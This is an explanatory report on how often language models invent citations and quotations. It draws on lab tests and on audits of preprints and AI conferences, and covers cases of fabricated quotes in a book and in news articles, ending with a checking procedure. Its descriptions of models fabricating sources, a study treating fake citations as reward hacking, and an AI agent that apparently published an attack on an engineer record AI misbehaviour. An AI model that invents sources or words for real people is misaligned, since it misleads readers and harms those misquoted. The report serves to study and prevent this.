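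The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Most errors were omissions, with 10.1% of all details missing and 1.8% invented.

That 1.8% is not comparable with the rates from Topaz and colleagues or Naser, because it is a percentage of details rather than whole references. The request in this test also named a real paper, so the model had little opportunity to invent one, and the test mainly measures corrupted references.

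The models' accuracy on individual details fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers published between 2010 and 2022 to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. For the recent group, GPT-5 got 23% of entries fully correct, Claude 29% and Gemini 39%. These figures overstate accuracy, because the scoring checked only the first surname in each author list. When the researchers required every surname to match, accuracy on authors fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

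### Tests of quotations

Quotations have no equivalent of a scholarly index, and far fewer studies measure how often models fabricate them. In Berman and colleagues' attribution test, which uses genuine quotations, GPT-5.1 did best, with 26.7% correct on one set and 22.6% on another. At least six of the 11 models scored below 10%.

Answers that named nobody also counted as incorrect, so GPT-5.1's error rate of three-quarters is not a misattribution rate. The speakers also included many people who are not household names, because the researchers chose them so that fame was equal across demographic groups. Among people of similar fame, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified white men about ten percentage points more often than white women, Black men or Black women. If this carries over to writing about AI, models would correctly attribute white men's comments on the subject more often than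 those of the other three groups.

Models did better when the researchers supplied the answer. In one version, the researchers included the quotation and its author in the prompt, along with four similar quotations, and asked only for a summary of the context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 omitted the correct author less than 3% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1 omitted the author 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the group.

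*QUILL*, an older project by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), did ask models to produce quotations. It gave them a passage with a gap and asked for a famous quotation to fill it. Each quotation scored 1 for authenticity if it was real and 0 if it wasn't, with separate scores for matching any source named in the passage, suiting the context, reading smoothly and being unusual. The researchers concluded that the models of the time struggled with the task and often fabricated quotations or credited the wrong person.

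They also built a collection of 32,022 quotations for models to draw on. Reviewers had already gone through the collection by hand, but when annotators checked 100 quotations from each of its three parts, one to three in each sample failed. A model that copies accurately from a quotation collection can therefore repeat an error in it.

The news answers that journalists assessed for the EBU and the BBC are closer to everyday use. Cases such as the false attribution to Zelensky show that the errors occur in answers to ordinary questions, but not how often. None of these tests gives a current figure for how often a model invents a quotation when someone asks for one.

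### How many published references don't exist

Zhao and colleagues, a team led from Cornell University, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections, where authors post work without waiting for peer review, and from a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The preprint collections were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

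Zhao and colleagues looked up each cited title in large databases of publications. A failed search doesn't prove that a work is invented, because databases have gaps and software sometimes misreads a reference. Searches also failed before chatbots existed, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. The researchers treated that earlier rate as background and attributed the increase since then to language models. For example, if 1.0% of references had failed before 2023 and 1.4% failed later, they would estimate that language models invented 0.4% of the later references.

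By August 2025, the estimated rates were:

| Collection | References to nonexistent works |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |

That is about one reference in 260 on arXiv and one in 50 on SSRN. The projection for all of 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated citations across the four collections, assuming the trends up to August continued until December. The method measures only the excess across a whole collection, so it can't identify any particular reference as false.

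The estimate depends on nothing else having raised the number of failed searches after 2022. There is decent evidence for this, since failed searches were more common in branches of science with more signs of AI-written text (correlation 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because authors in a hurry might both use AI more and make more mistakes of their own.

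Other features of the method probably make the estimate too low. A real title with invented authors usually counted as a match. A title could also pass if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, even if nobody could find the work. Zhao and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, which seems reasonable.

The false references were spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. But in an earlier audit of biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues found an article on surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

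Affected papers tended to come from less experienced researchers working alone or in small teams. On arXiv, their last-listed authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last-listed authors on comparable papers. Screening removed only some of the errors. Submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected had a far higher rate of nonexistent citations (2.2%) than accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent citations still got through. Zhao and colleagues also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained.

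### Why false references favor prominent names

Many false references list invented people, but others name real researchers. Zhao and colleagues compared those researchers with researchers named in genuine references from the same month and field. Those named in false references had published 68.8% more papers and received 58.3% more citations, and they were somewhat more likely to have male names.

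This is consistent with models' tendency to generate familiar names, and with the false NeurIPS references that name Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks. It is therefore worth checking that an AI safety paper exists even when the citation lists a famous author.

The real references in the same papers were also skewed toward prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models recommended many of those references too. If so, deleting every nonexistent reference would leave some of the distortion, because the remaining references would still come from a narrower group of people.

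### Audits of AI conferences

Conference audits usually report the share of papers with at least one false reference, which is much higher than the share of references that are false. If errors fell at random, and 0.39% of references were false, about 14% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one. In practice fewer papers are affected, because some authors check their references and others don't, so the errors cluster.

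*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) shows the clearest increase. It covers all 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology, in 2024 and 2025. The number of papers with at least one hallucinated citation rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last of these conferences, the share was 3.7%.

Sakai and colleagues checked by hand every paper their software flagged and found a hallucinated citation in only one in ten. The software looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences, so the true numbers are probably higher.

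The audit that received the most attention came from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 papers and published 100 citations that staff had confirmed were false. Their article gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51, while Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, and Ansari give 53. Either number is about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

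GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding a problem. Goldman reports that ICLR, another major AI conference, had hired the company to check submissions. But GPTZero published the references, so anyone can check them, and Ansari analyzed all 100. The company's claim that its tool is more than 99% accurate is harder to assess from a list that includes only the tool's successes. The conference's board replied that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and that an author might have asked a model to format a citation. That is a fair point about the papers' results, but it doesn't help a reader who tries to find the cited work.

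One paper accounts for at least 13 of the 100 false citations. It is about how to measure a language model's uncertainty, which researchers use to detect hallucinations.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report a much higher figure for the same conference. They ran their own program, RefChecker, on papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and the security conference USENIX Security. Hallucinated citations were usually less than 1% of references, but in 2025 about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two hallucinated citations.

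That would be roughly 260 NeurIPS papers with at least two flagged citations, compared with GPTZero's 51 or 53 papers with at least one. Part of the gap probably comes from what each audit counted. RefChecker counts "likely" hallucinations, including real papers cited with substantially wrong author lists. GPTZero published only confirmed cases and said it had found hundreds. The true share for NeurIPS 2025 is therefore uncertain by a factor of about five, and 1.1% is best read as a minimum.

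*Testing Our Foundations* used the strictest definition. The researchers confirmed 30 hallucinated references among the 113,588 in computing education papers published since 2021. The 30 were in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Thirteen of the 30 appeared to be entirely invented, and the other 17 attached false authors to real titles.

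| Audit | Papers | What it counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | At least one hallucinated citation, confirmed by hand | 2.59% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least one false citation, confirmed by staff | About 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | At least two likely hallucinated citations | About 5% |
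| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | At least one citation with provably false details | 2.3% |

A much higher number also circulates. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that software could not trace 17.0% of 5,514 citations in 50 surveys of AI research. The paper describes this as a sign of decay in the literature, but its own breakdown doesn't support such a strong reading. In 78.5% of the untraceable cases, the likely cause was that the software had garbled the text while extracting it from a PDF. Only 48 citations, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. İlter has since retitled the work *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

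### Why the two rates are so far apart

A model may fabricate a third of the references it gives while fewer than 1% of published references are false. The two figures are compatible because most published references don't come straight from a model. Leaving aside false references that authors copy from one another, the relationship is roughly:

published rate = share of references taken from a model × share of those that are fabricated × share of fabrications that authors and reviewers miss

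The published rate of fabricated references isn't enough to determine how reliable the models are or how carefully authors check, because different combinations can produce the same rate. To use invented numbers, suppose 4% of references come from a model, 40% of those are fabrications, and 25% of the fabrications survive checking. The published rate is then 0.4%, close to the estimate for arXiv. The rate is also 0.4% if 20% of references come from a model, 10% of those are fabrications, and 20% of the fabrications survive checking.

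The tests also differ from ordinary use. Naser, like Topaz and colleagues, turned off web search and asked for references, while an author may use web search, supply a paper or ask only for formatting. Zhao and colleagues argue that laboratory rates are an upper bound because they leave out the person who reads the answer.

The two kinds of study also count different errors. Zhao and colleagues counted only titles that don't exist, while Naser's main measure includes many real papers cited with wrong details. Neither counts unsupported citations, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common than nonexistent ones. The published rate of 0.39% therefore excludes references with other kinds of errors.

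### Whether newer models and web search have helped

Newer models fabricate less on average. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. They got every detail right 31.8% of the time, compared with 14.9% for all 26. Part of the improvement may come from newer training data rather than better handling of uncertainty.

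Newer models don't always fabricate fewer references. In Naser's test, OpenAI's fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. With the looser matching, OpenAI's rate still fell and Anthropic's still rose, but both changes were smaller.

The effect of web search is harder to measure because none of these studies gave a model the same open request for references with and without search. In the BibTeX study, models with search still made many errors, especially for recent papers. Models also differ in how well they use search. For papers from 2025 and 2026, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of details right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

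When researchers had the models revise their entries against records from a reference database, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

The rate of false references in published papers was still rising in August 2025, when Zhao and colleagues' data ended. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which made it easier to generate whole lists of references. If so, the number of false references in print could keep growing even as each answer became more reliable, because people were asking for many more references.

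The SIGCSE figures show the increase continuing into early 2026, but only for one small field. These audits don't cover papers published in the second half of 2026, and the laboratory tests don't cover models released since May. Fabrication may have fallen since then, as both models and checking tools have changed.

### What to expect in writing about AI risk

None of these audits treats AI risk as a separate category. Sakai and colleagues come closest by comparing research areas at EMNLP 2025. "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" was among the areas with higher shares of affected papers. The area was new that year, and they suggest that conferences may struggle to find qualified reviewers for new subjects.

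That result is suggestive but weak. Across the main papers and the conference's second tier, known as Findings, the share was about 3.3%. An area with 100 papers would have only three or four affected at that rate, so one or two more would noticeably change its ranking. The area also includes technical work on how chatbots respond to harmful requests, which is only part of the literature on AI risk. One false reference that Sakai and colleagues document does fall within it: a nonexistent 2024 paper titled "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jail-breaking method for llms". (Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions.)

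Otherwise, the best available guide is the text's field. Most research on AI risk falls in computer science or social science, the two areas where Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates. The arXiv and SSRN figures give a rough estimate of the share of references that are false. A paper with 50 references would have an average of 0.2 false ones at the arXiv rate and about one at the SSRN rate, though many papers would have none and a few would have several. These rates date from August 2025 and were rising, so they may be too low now.

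AI papers are well represented in training data, and Naser found the lowest rate of hallucinated citations in that field. But much of the writing on AI risk is recent, and models did worse on recent work both in Naser's test and in the BibTeX study. Naser also describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. By analogy, a request for well-known papers on AI alignment should be less likely to produce fabricated citations than a request for work from the past year on a narrow question.

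The audits also leave out a large part of the literature. Blog posts, forum discussions and reports from research organizations matter a great deal in debates about AI risk, but scholarly databases cover them poorly. Zhao and colleagues removed references that looked nonacademic before calculating their rates, so an invented blog post or policy report could go uncounted. The published rates don't measure how common such fabrications are.

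Rates like the 0.39% measured on arXiv also don't apply to text that nobody has checked. An AI-written article or a list of references pasted from a chatbot is closer to the laboratory tests, where models without web search fabricated from about one in ten references to nearly all of them. That range is a better starting estimate for any reference known to come directly from a model.

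## How invented quotations about AI got into print

Some websites have a language model write whole articles about AI, including the quotations. Other false quotations come from people who wrote their own text and used a model only for research, note-taking or editing. A wary reader may dismiss an unfamiliar website, but the writers in the two best-documented cases had good reputations and knew that chatbots invent things. One had written a book about truth, and the other was a reporter who covered AI.

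### Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*

Rosenbaum runs the Sustainable Media Center, a nonprofit that brings together people from journalism and technology. His book came out in May 2026 with a foreword by Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and Wired ran an excerpt.

A chapter on AI lies attributes a false quotation about AI and ethics to Kara Swisher. The quotation describes the most sophisticated language model as "like a mirror" that "reflects our own morality back at us" and as "not bound by Asimov's laws or any ethical framework", a reference to the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Swisher told the New York Times that she never said this, according to the report reprinted in the Miami Herald.

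Another chapter, on teenagers and fabricated videos, credits two passages to *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. One begins "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth". Barrett said that neither passage is in her book and that both are wrong. In her view, emotions are not reactions at all, and there are no "emotional signals", only signals that the brain interprets as emotional. These inventions are a more serious error than this book's quotation from Broussard, whose words were real but credited to the wrong source.

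In October, Rosenbaum (2026) said in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that he wrote the book himself over four years and used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language. He blames the invented quotations on the editing stage, when he says AI "fixed" some quotations.

That explanation fits the McIntyre quotation, which is half genuine. It fits the lines attributed to Barrett less well, because she rejected the ideas as well as the words, and light polishing would probably have kept some of her ideas. Those lines look more like something a model wrote when asked what Barrett had written. Earlier drafts would show which explanation is right for each quotation.

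Rosenbaum knew about the problem. According to *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, an article about the book, he gave ChatGPT a transcript, asked for five good quotations, and got some that weren't in the transcript. While writing the book, he also found dead links, false identifiers and quotations with no source. He says these were easy to catch, but some errors that read smoothly stayed in the book.

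The manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders challenged citations. Even so, Rosenbaum later found 26 faulty quotations.

The five rounds do not seem to have really tested the quotations. If each round had caught half of the false quotations still in the text, the manuscript would have had to start with 832 (26 × 2⁵) for 26 to survive. That is about twice the number of citations the book now has. Either the rounds caught far fewer than half, or many of the false quotations were added late.

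Comparing even a few quotations with their sources would probably have revealed the problem. If the book had 400 quotations and 26 were false, checking 20 at random would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

Reviewers didn't notice either. Schaub, reporting the affair for Kirkus Reviews, notes that the magazine's own critic had called the book "a brisk, conversational exploration of artificial intelligence". Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at the New York Times, noticed. Five days after publication he asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and two days later the story was on the front page.

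The published counts differ. Rosenbaum first admitted to "a handful" of bad quotations, and the Times found more than half a dozen in the sections it reviewed. Harbinger (2026) gives about 20 in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview, and says some 30 people who worked on the book missed them. The figures of 20 and 26 may be compatible, because the podcast notes count "AI-fabricated" quotations, while the 26 may include genuine quotations attributed to the wrong source.

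Organizers canceled events, and a podcast dropped an episode it had already recorded. Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition, for which he confirmed a new quotation with Swisher. Futurism's *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit* reports that Rosenbaum would be "much more suspicious" of AI output but had no intention of writing without it.

Rosenbaum's October essay also contains a questionable quotation. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the answer in quotation marks, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The quotation may well match the chatbot's output exactly, but a reader could easily mistake it for a statement by the company.

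### Ars Technica's story about an AI agent

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story that attributed quotations to Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, that he had never said. The story covered an incident in which an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, had apparently published an article attacking him. Of the cases here, this one is closest to AI risk because the story was about an AI system that seemed to act against a particular person.

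Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the story's two authors, explained what had happened in a public statement, which Harrison Dupré quotes at length in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards was working from bed with a fever when he tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, that was supposed to extract verbatim passages from source material and list them for his outline. The tool didn't work, so he turned to ChatGPT to find out why. During that exchange, he said, he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words".

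Edwards had wanted exact quotations, and that may be why the error got through. A paraphrase on a list of verbatim extracts looks like the other entries, so the writer has little reason to doubt it later. This is an inference, since the statement as quoted doesn't explain how the paraphrase ended up in quotation marks.

Harrison Dupré also doesn't say whether ChatGPT could read Shambaugh's text or had little to work from, as happens when a website blocks automated readers.

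Nobody compared the quotations with what Shambaugh had actually written or said. Edwards said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in the error. Orland evidently hadn't checked the quotations, even though he shared the byline.

Shambaugh pointed out the false quotations. Two days after publication, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) announced the retraction. It said the site allows AI-generated material only when it is labeled and shown for demonstration, and that this rule "was not followed here". Edwards maintained that people had written the article and that the site had always respected its ban on AI-generated articles.

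In their statements, Edwards understood the policy as a rule about who writes the article, while his editor applied it to every sentence, including the quotations. The editor's reading is safer because a rule about only the writing of the article doesn't cover a reporter's notes.

Ars Technica reviewed recent work and found no other problems. By the end of the month it had dismissed Edwards.

The New York Times, which exposed Rosenbaum, made much the same mistake as Ars Technica that spring when it misquoted Pierre Poilievre. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) lists the misquotation among the main AI mishaps at news publishers.

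### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Vandermeersch was also an experienced journalist. After editing NRC and running the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis, he became the company's "Journalism and Society" fellow and wrote a Substack newsletter. One piece discussed a Columbia Journalism Review issue on the future of journalism and attributed invented quotations to eight commentators, academics and journalists.

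Vandermeersch said he had summarized reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. With this method, the model may add something that isn't in the report, and the writer may then turn a sentence of the summary into a quotation. Checking the original report would reveal both errors.

Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, suspected that the piece contained AI errors. He couldn't find the quotations anywhere, and went on to examine the rest of the newsletter. According to CJR, 15 of the 53 posts (28%) contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. Mediahuis suspended the newsletter's writer.

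The same article describes the work a false quotation makes for the person misquoted. Its author, one of the eight, looked for any occasion that could have been the source of the disputed remark about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI Overviews suggested a speech by someone else, which quoted the author, but on a different subject.

### Websites that generate whole articles

Other publishers use the model for much more of the work. In February 2024, Biharprabha, a news site in the Indian state of Bihar, published a story about offensive output from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta. The story quoted Emily Bender as saying that the release "demonstrates that Meta continues to struggle with addressing biases and misinformation". That quotation and a second one in the same article are false.

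Bender asked the site for an explanation, and its co-founder replied that the staff had prompted Google's Gemini to create a story about the chatbot's latest blunder. In *AI Invents Quote From Real Person in Article by Bihar News Site*, The Quint could not establish whether anyone edited the story. The byline was "BP Staff", and the site did not tell readers that a model had written the text.

Bender found the article herself. She gives many interviews and doesn't always hear when they appear, so she occasionally searches news sites for her own name. The site that published the article removed the quotation and added a retraction at the bottom of the page.

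The same thing had already happened to another AI researcher. In 2023 a site called Enlightened Mindset published an AI-generated article with an invented quotation attributed to Reuben Binns, who studies machine learning and data protection at Oxford. Binns predicted that within a few years having quotations invented by AI would "not be an unusual experience" for anyone whose name is online.

In October 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University set up an AI agent to sort through news alerts and report when anyone cited the center's research. Within a week, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia, and the agent began finding articles in which Emily Bell, the center's director, commented on it.

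CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) reproduces a false quotation from a site called Berawang News. The site quoted "Dr. Emily Bell" as saying that using AI to share information "could be transformative" but "raises questions about accountability and ethics". Bell never said this, and she doesn't have a doctorate. At least two other sites published invented comments by her about Grokipedia.

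The publishers haven't explained how they produce their articles, but there is strong circumstantial evidence that a model writes them. Berawang News credits its article to John M. Anderson and says in his biography that he worked at the Washington Post and Politico. The real John Anderson did work there, but he has nothing to do with the site. Another site in the group credits the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour with dozens of articles a day, on subjects from soccer to the price of Bitcoin. There is little sign of any editorial checks.

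### The Electronic Frontier Foundation

In 2025, staff at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, found quotations falsely attributed to the organization in four publications, though only some of the stories were about AI.

In June that year, the technology site WinBuzzer reported on a lawsuit accusing Microsoft of training AI on pirated books. The story attributed a false quotation to EFF's Corynne McSherry and linked to an article of hers that did not exist. The same journalist repeated the quotation in July and August. In another June story, he attributed a false quotation to Eva Galperin, EFF's director of cybersecurity, again with a dead link. Both quotations contained the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card", which suggests that one tool composed them, although two people may well use the same cliché.

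The journalist was Markus Kasanmascheff, the site's founder and editor. When EFF contacted him, he said he used AI tools for research, source analysis and citations, and edited every article by hand. He had already noticed that the tools tended to invent quotations from EFF in particular, but he didn't know why. One possible reason is that stories about lawsuits and privacy disputes so often quote EFF that a model imitating them would tend to include an EFF quotation too.

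In an article on neighborhood surveillance, the Arabian Post quoted Linh Nguyen, whom it described as a privacy advocate at EFF. Nobody at EFF remembers a colleague of that name, and the staff could find no such person working on digital privacy elsewhere, so both the expert and the quotation were apparently invented. The other people quoted in these stories were real EFF staff.

The publications responded differently. Kasanmascheff apologized, and the Arabian Post took its article down. The online magazine Wander never answered a request for a retraction. WebProNews didn't reply to an inquiry about a false quotation attributed to Galperin in July, and in September it published another, attributed to McSherry.

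### How the cases compare

| Case | What the model did | What could have exposed the error | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbaum | Research, summaries and editing | The books and interviews he cited | A reporter at another publication |
| Ars Technica | Was meant to help extract quotations | Shambaugh's own words | Shambaugh |
| Vandermeersch | Summarized reports | The reports | A freelance journalist |
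| WinBuzzer | Research and citations | The links, which led nowhere | EFF |
| Biharprabha | Generated the story | A request for the source of the quotation | Bender |
| Berawang News | Apparently generated the article | A request for the source of the quotation | The Tow Center |

Rosenbaum, Edwards and Vandermeersch all worked from real material, so most of their false quotations could be checked against a source and replaced with the correct words, if there were any. Biharprabha had no interview or notes behind the quotations in its story, so it could only delete them. When a doubtful quotation appears in a careful publication, the speaker may therefore have said something similar. This is much less likely on a site that publishes AI-generated articles.

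WinBuzzer falls between these two kinds of publisher. Its editor says he worked on every article by hand, but the quotations he published had no real source, like those on the generated sites. Editing by hand does little to catch invented quotations if the editor works only on the wording.

None of the publishers is known to have found its own error. The person misquoted, or that person's organization, noticed it in four of the six cases, and an outside journalist did in the other two. This pattern may be partly due to the fact that editors who catch a false quotation before publication have no reason to announce it. The pattern also means that the known cases favor people who are alive, follow their own press coverage and can get an editor's attention.

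Editors who are deceived about an author often learn the truth from something other than the text. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a fake author. According to Tobitt, nothing seemed suspicious until the author sent an invoice under a different name, and a similar mismatch had exposed a fake contributor to Wired the year before.

### Why a plausible line survives editing

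Lee McIntyre told the Times that the ideas in the quotations it had flagged were all "concordant with my work". Bender said the line attributed to her didn't sound like something she would say, "though I could see how someone might think it could". A natural conclusion is that false quotations get into print because models imitate people accurately.

Some of the invented quotations that were published were poor imitations. Barrett found that hers contradicted her research. Swisher said that hers made her "sound like I have a stick up my butt". WebProNews attributed a statement to McSherry that EFF describes as "not at all in line" with its position. To get into print, a false quotation evidently has to match only an editor's impression of the speaker's views, not the views themselves. That impression comes largely from the same articles and interviews that a model learns from, so an editor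 who asks whether a line sounds like the speaker is mostly repeating the model's prediction rather than checking it.

Checking whether quotations sound convincing achieves little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5% of the quotations in a manuscript are false, and an editor finds 95% of the genuine ones and 90% of the false ones convincing. Of the quotations the editor passes, 4.7% are still false. The check could even raise the share of false quotations. If the awkwardness of real speech put the editor off, so that only 85% of the genuine quotations but 95% of the false ones seemed convincing, 5.6% of those passed would be false.

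Repeating the check adds little, because the next editor tends to believe the same lines. The early rounds remove the errors that look odd, so the ones left look right. That would explain how 26 bad quotations in Rosenbaum's book could survive five rounds of editing.

Many of the invented quotations are also vague. The remark that AI "raises questions about accountability and ethics" could have come from almost anyone who has commented on the technology, and it contains no date, number or event for a fact-checker to verify. The details around a quotation can be easier to check. Berawang News credited Bell with a doctorate she doesn't have, and Biharprabha called Bender a "leading AI ethics researcher" when she is a professor of linguistics.

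A quotation that supports the author's argument is also less likely to be checked. The false half of the McIntyre quotation, that falsehood works "to displace truth as a societal value", is close to the thesis of a book about the future of truth. Swisher's supposed words sum up the chapter they appear in.

People disagree about how much to blame the technology. Rosenbaum takes responsibility for the errors but also argues that the old standards of proofreading and fact-checking were inadequate for AI's believable fictions. Miller's Book Review's *The Wrong Fight over AI and Writing* replies that authors have always misattributed things, and that a conscientious author checks the quotations. That reply seems right for authors, since the old method of looking for Barrett's lines in her book would have worked.

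Rosenbaum's argument is stronger when it comes to editors. Before language models, an editor could reasonably assume that the author had read or heard a quotation somewhere, and editing could deal with mistakes such as a miscopied word or a wrong page number. When a model is used for the research or the writing, a quotation may reach the editor without anyone having seen an original, and the editor can't tell this from the manuscript.

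## Using a language model without publishing its inventions

A writer on AI risk can use a chatbot for research and editing and still publish only genuine quotations, as long as the words come from the source and never from the chatbot's output. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Get the source itself, whether it is a paper, a book, a transcript or a recording.
2. Give the text to the model and ask where it discusses the point, not what the person said.
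3. Accept a quotation only if a text search finds the same words in the source.
4. Save the quotation with its source and a page number or timestamp.
5. After every round of editing, compare each quotation in the draft with the saved text.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate tests, mostly on medical questions or scholarly references, so applying it to writing about AI risk is an inference.

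### Where the words come from

Relying on the model's memory is the easiest option but the least reliable. Without web search, the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested fabricated a reference in 10% to 98% of their responses. A quotation the model produces this way can suggest what to look for, but it isn't evidence that anyone said it.

Using web search takes little more effort and often helps prevent invented references. *Trust, truth and transparency* examined the references that nine AI tools gave for surgical information. Five of the tools, including two Perplexity search products, gave no invented references, while 34% of Grok 3's were invented.

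But a model that searches can find the right paper and still get its details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, models searched the web for 97% of the entries, yet only 84% of the details in those entries were correct. The researchers think the models often reconstructed the details from memory after finding the paper, though the search products don't show where each detail came from.

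A working link is weak evidence that a citation is real unless someone reads the page it opens. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o supplied identifiers for 33 fabricated references, and 21 of those identifiers led to real but unrelated articles.

Supplying the document takes the most effort. The writer may have to buy a book or find a recording, and may not be allowed to upload it. A scanned PDF may contain only pictures of pages, so it helps to check that the text can be selected before giving the file to a model. With the document supplied, the model can work from the original wording, and the writer can check its answer against the source.

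### How well models quote from supplied text

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and asked 222 questions about them. The models had to support every claim with a quotation copied word for word. For 11 of the models, at least 94% of the quotations matched the guideline, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 100%. The other three, all smaller models, scored between 66% and 79%. The researchers wrote the questions so that the guidelines contained the answers, which makes these results close to a best case.

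*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) had less consistent results. Four models received a company's entire public record and instructions to answer only from it, with exact quotations. Depending on the model, 1% to 30% of the answers that cited a record included a quotation that was not verbatim.

A quotation can be copied exactly and still not support the claim it is attached to. Claude Opus 5 provided verbatim quotations for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims. In one answer, it recommended starting low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation contained only a recommendation for aspirin, with no starting time. The missing support was usually elsewhere in the text the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search that text for supporting passages, the share of supported claims rose to 85%.

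Some claims were also stronger than the quotations, for example with "should" changed to "must". The equivalent in writing about AI risk would be using a real quotation about what might happen as evidence that the speaker expects it.

Asking a model for locations is therefore safer than asking it for quotations. A writer might ask for every page on which an author discusses loss of control, with the first few words of each passage, then search the source for those words, read the passage and copy from it. If the model gets the words wrong, the search fails and the false quotation stays out of the draft.

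Asking a language model for finished quotations is faster, but the writer may skip reading the sources, and the accuracy of every quotation then depends on checking it afterward. A text search would have shown that a quotation in Benj Edwards's Ars Technica story was a paraphrase.

### What instructions achieve

A common precaution is to tell the model to "cite only real sources". This can make the model cite less, but without a search tool or documents, it still has nothing to check a source against.

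The closest test is *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 open models in several wordings. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. That leaves fewer chances for fabrication, but it doesn't show that the remaining citations were more reliable.

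Asking for citations, by contrast, clearly did harm. The nine models trained to follow instructions fabricated or misused a citation in an estimated 34% of answers to a plain question, and in 74% when asked for at least two academic citations. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

Models can also follow an instruction about citations but give references that can't be matched to real works. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) required references from a set range of years. Nearly all the references had dates in that range, but for Claude Sonnet, the share that software could match to a real work fell from 38% to 12%. Part of the fall is probably because the years were mostly recent and therefore less familiar to the models.

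Asking again doesn't seem to help either. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that each chatbot invented references at about the same rate when the prompt was repeated.

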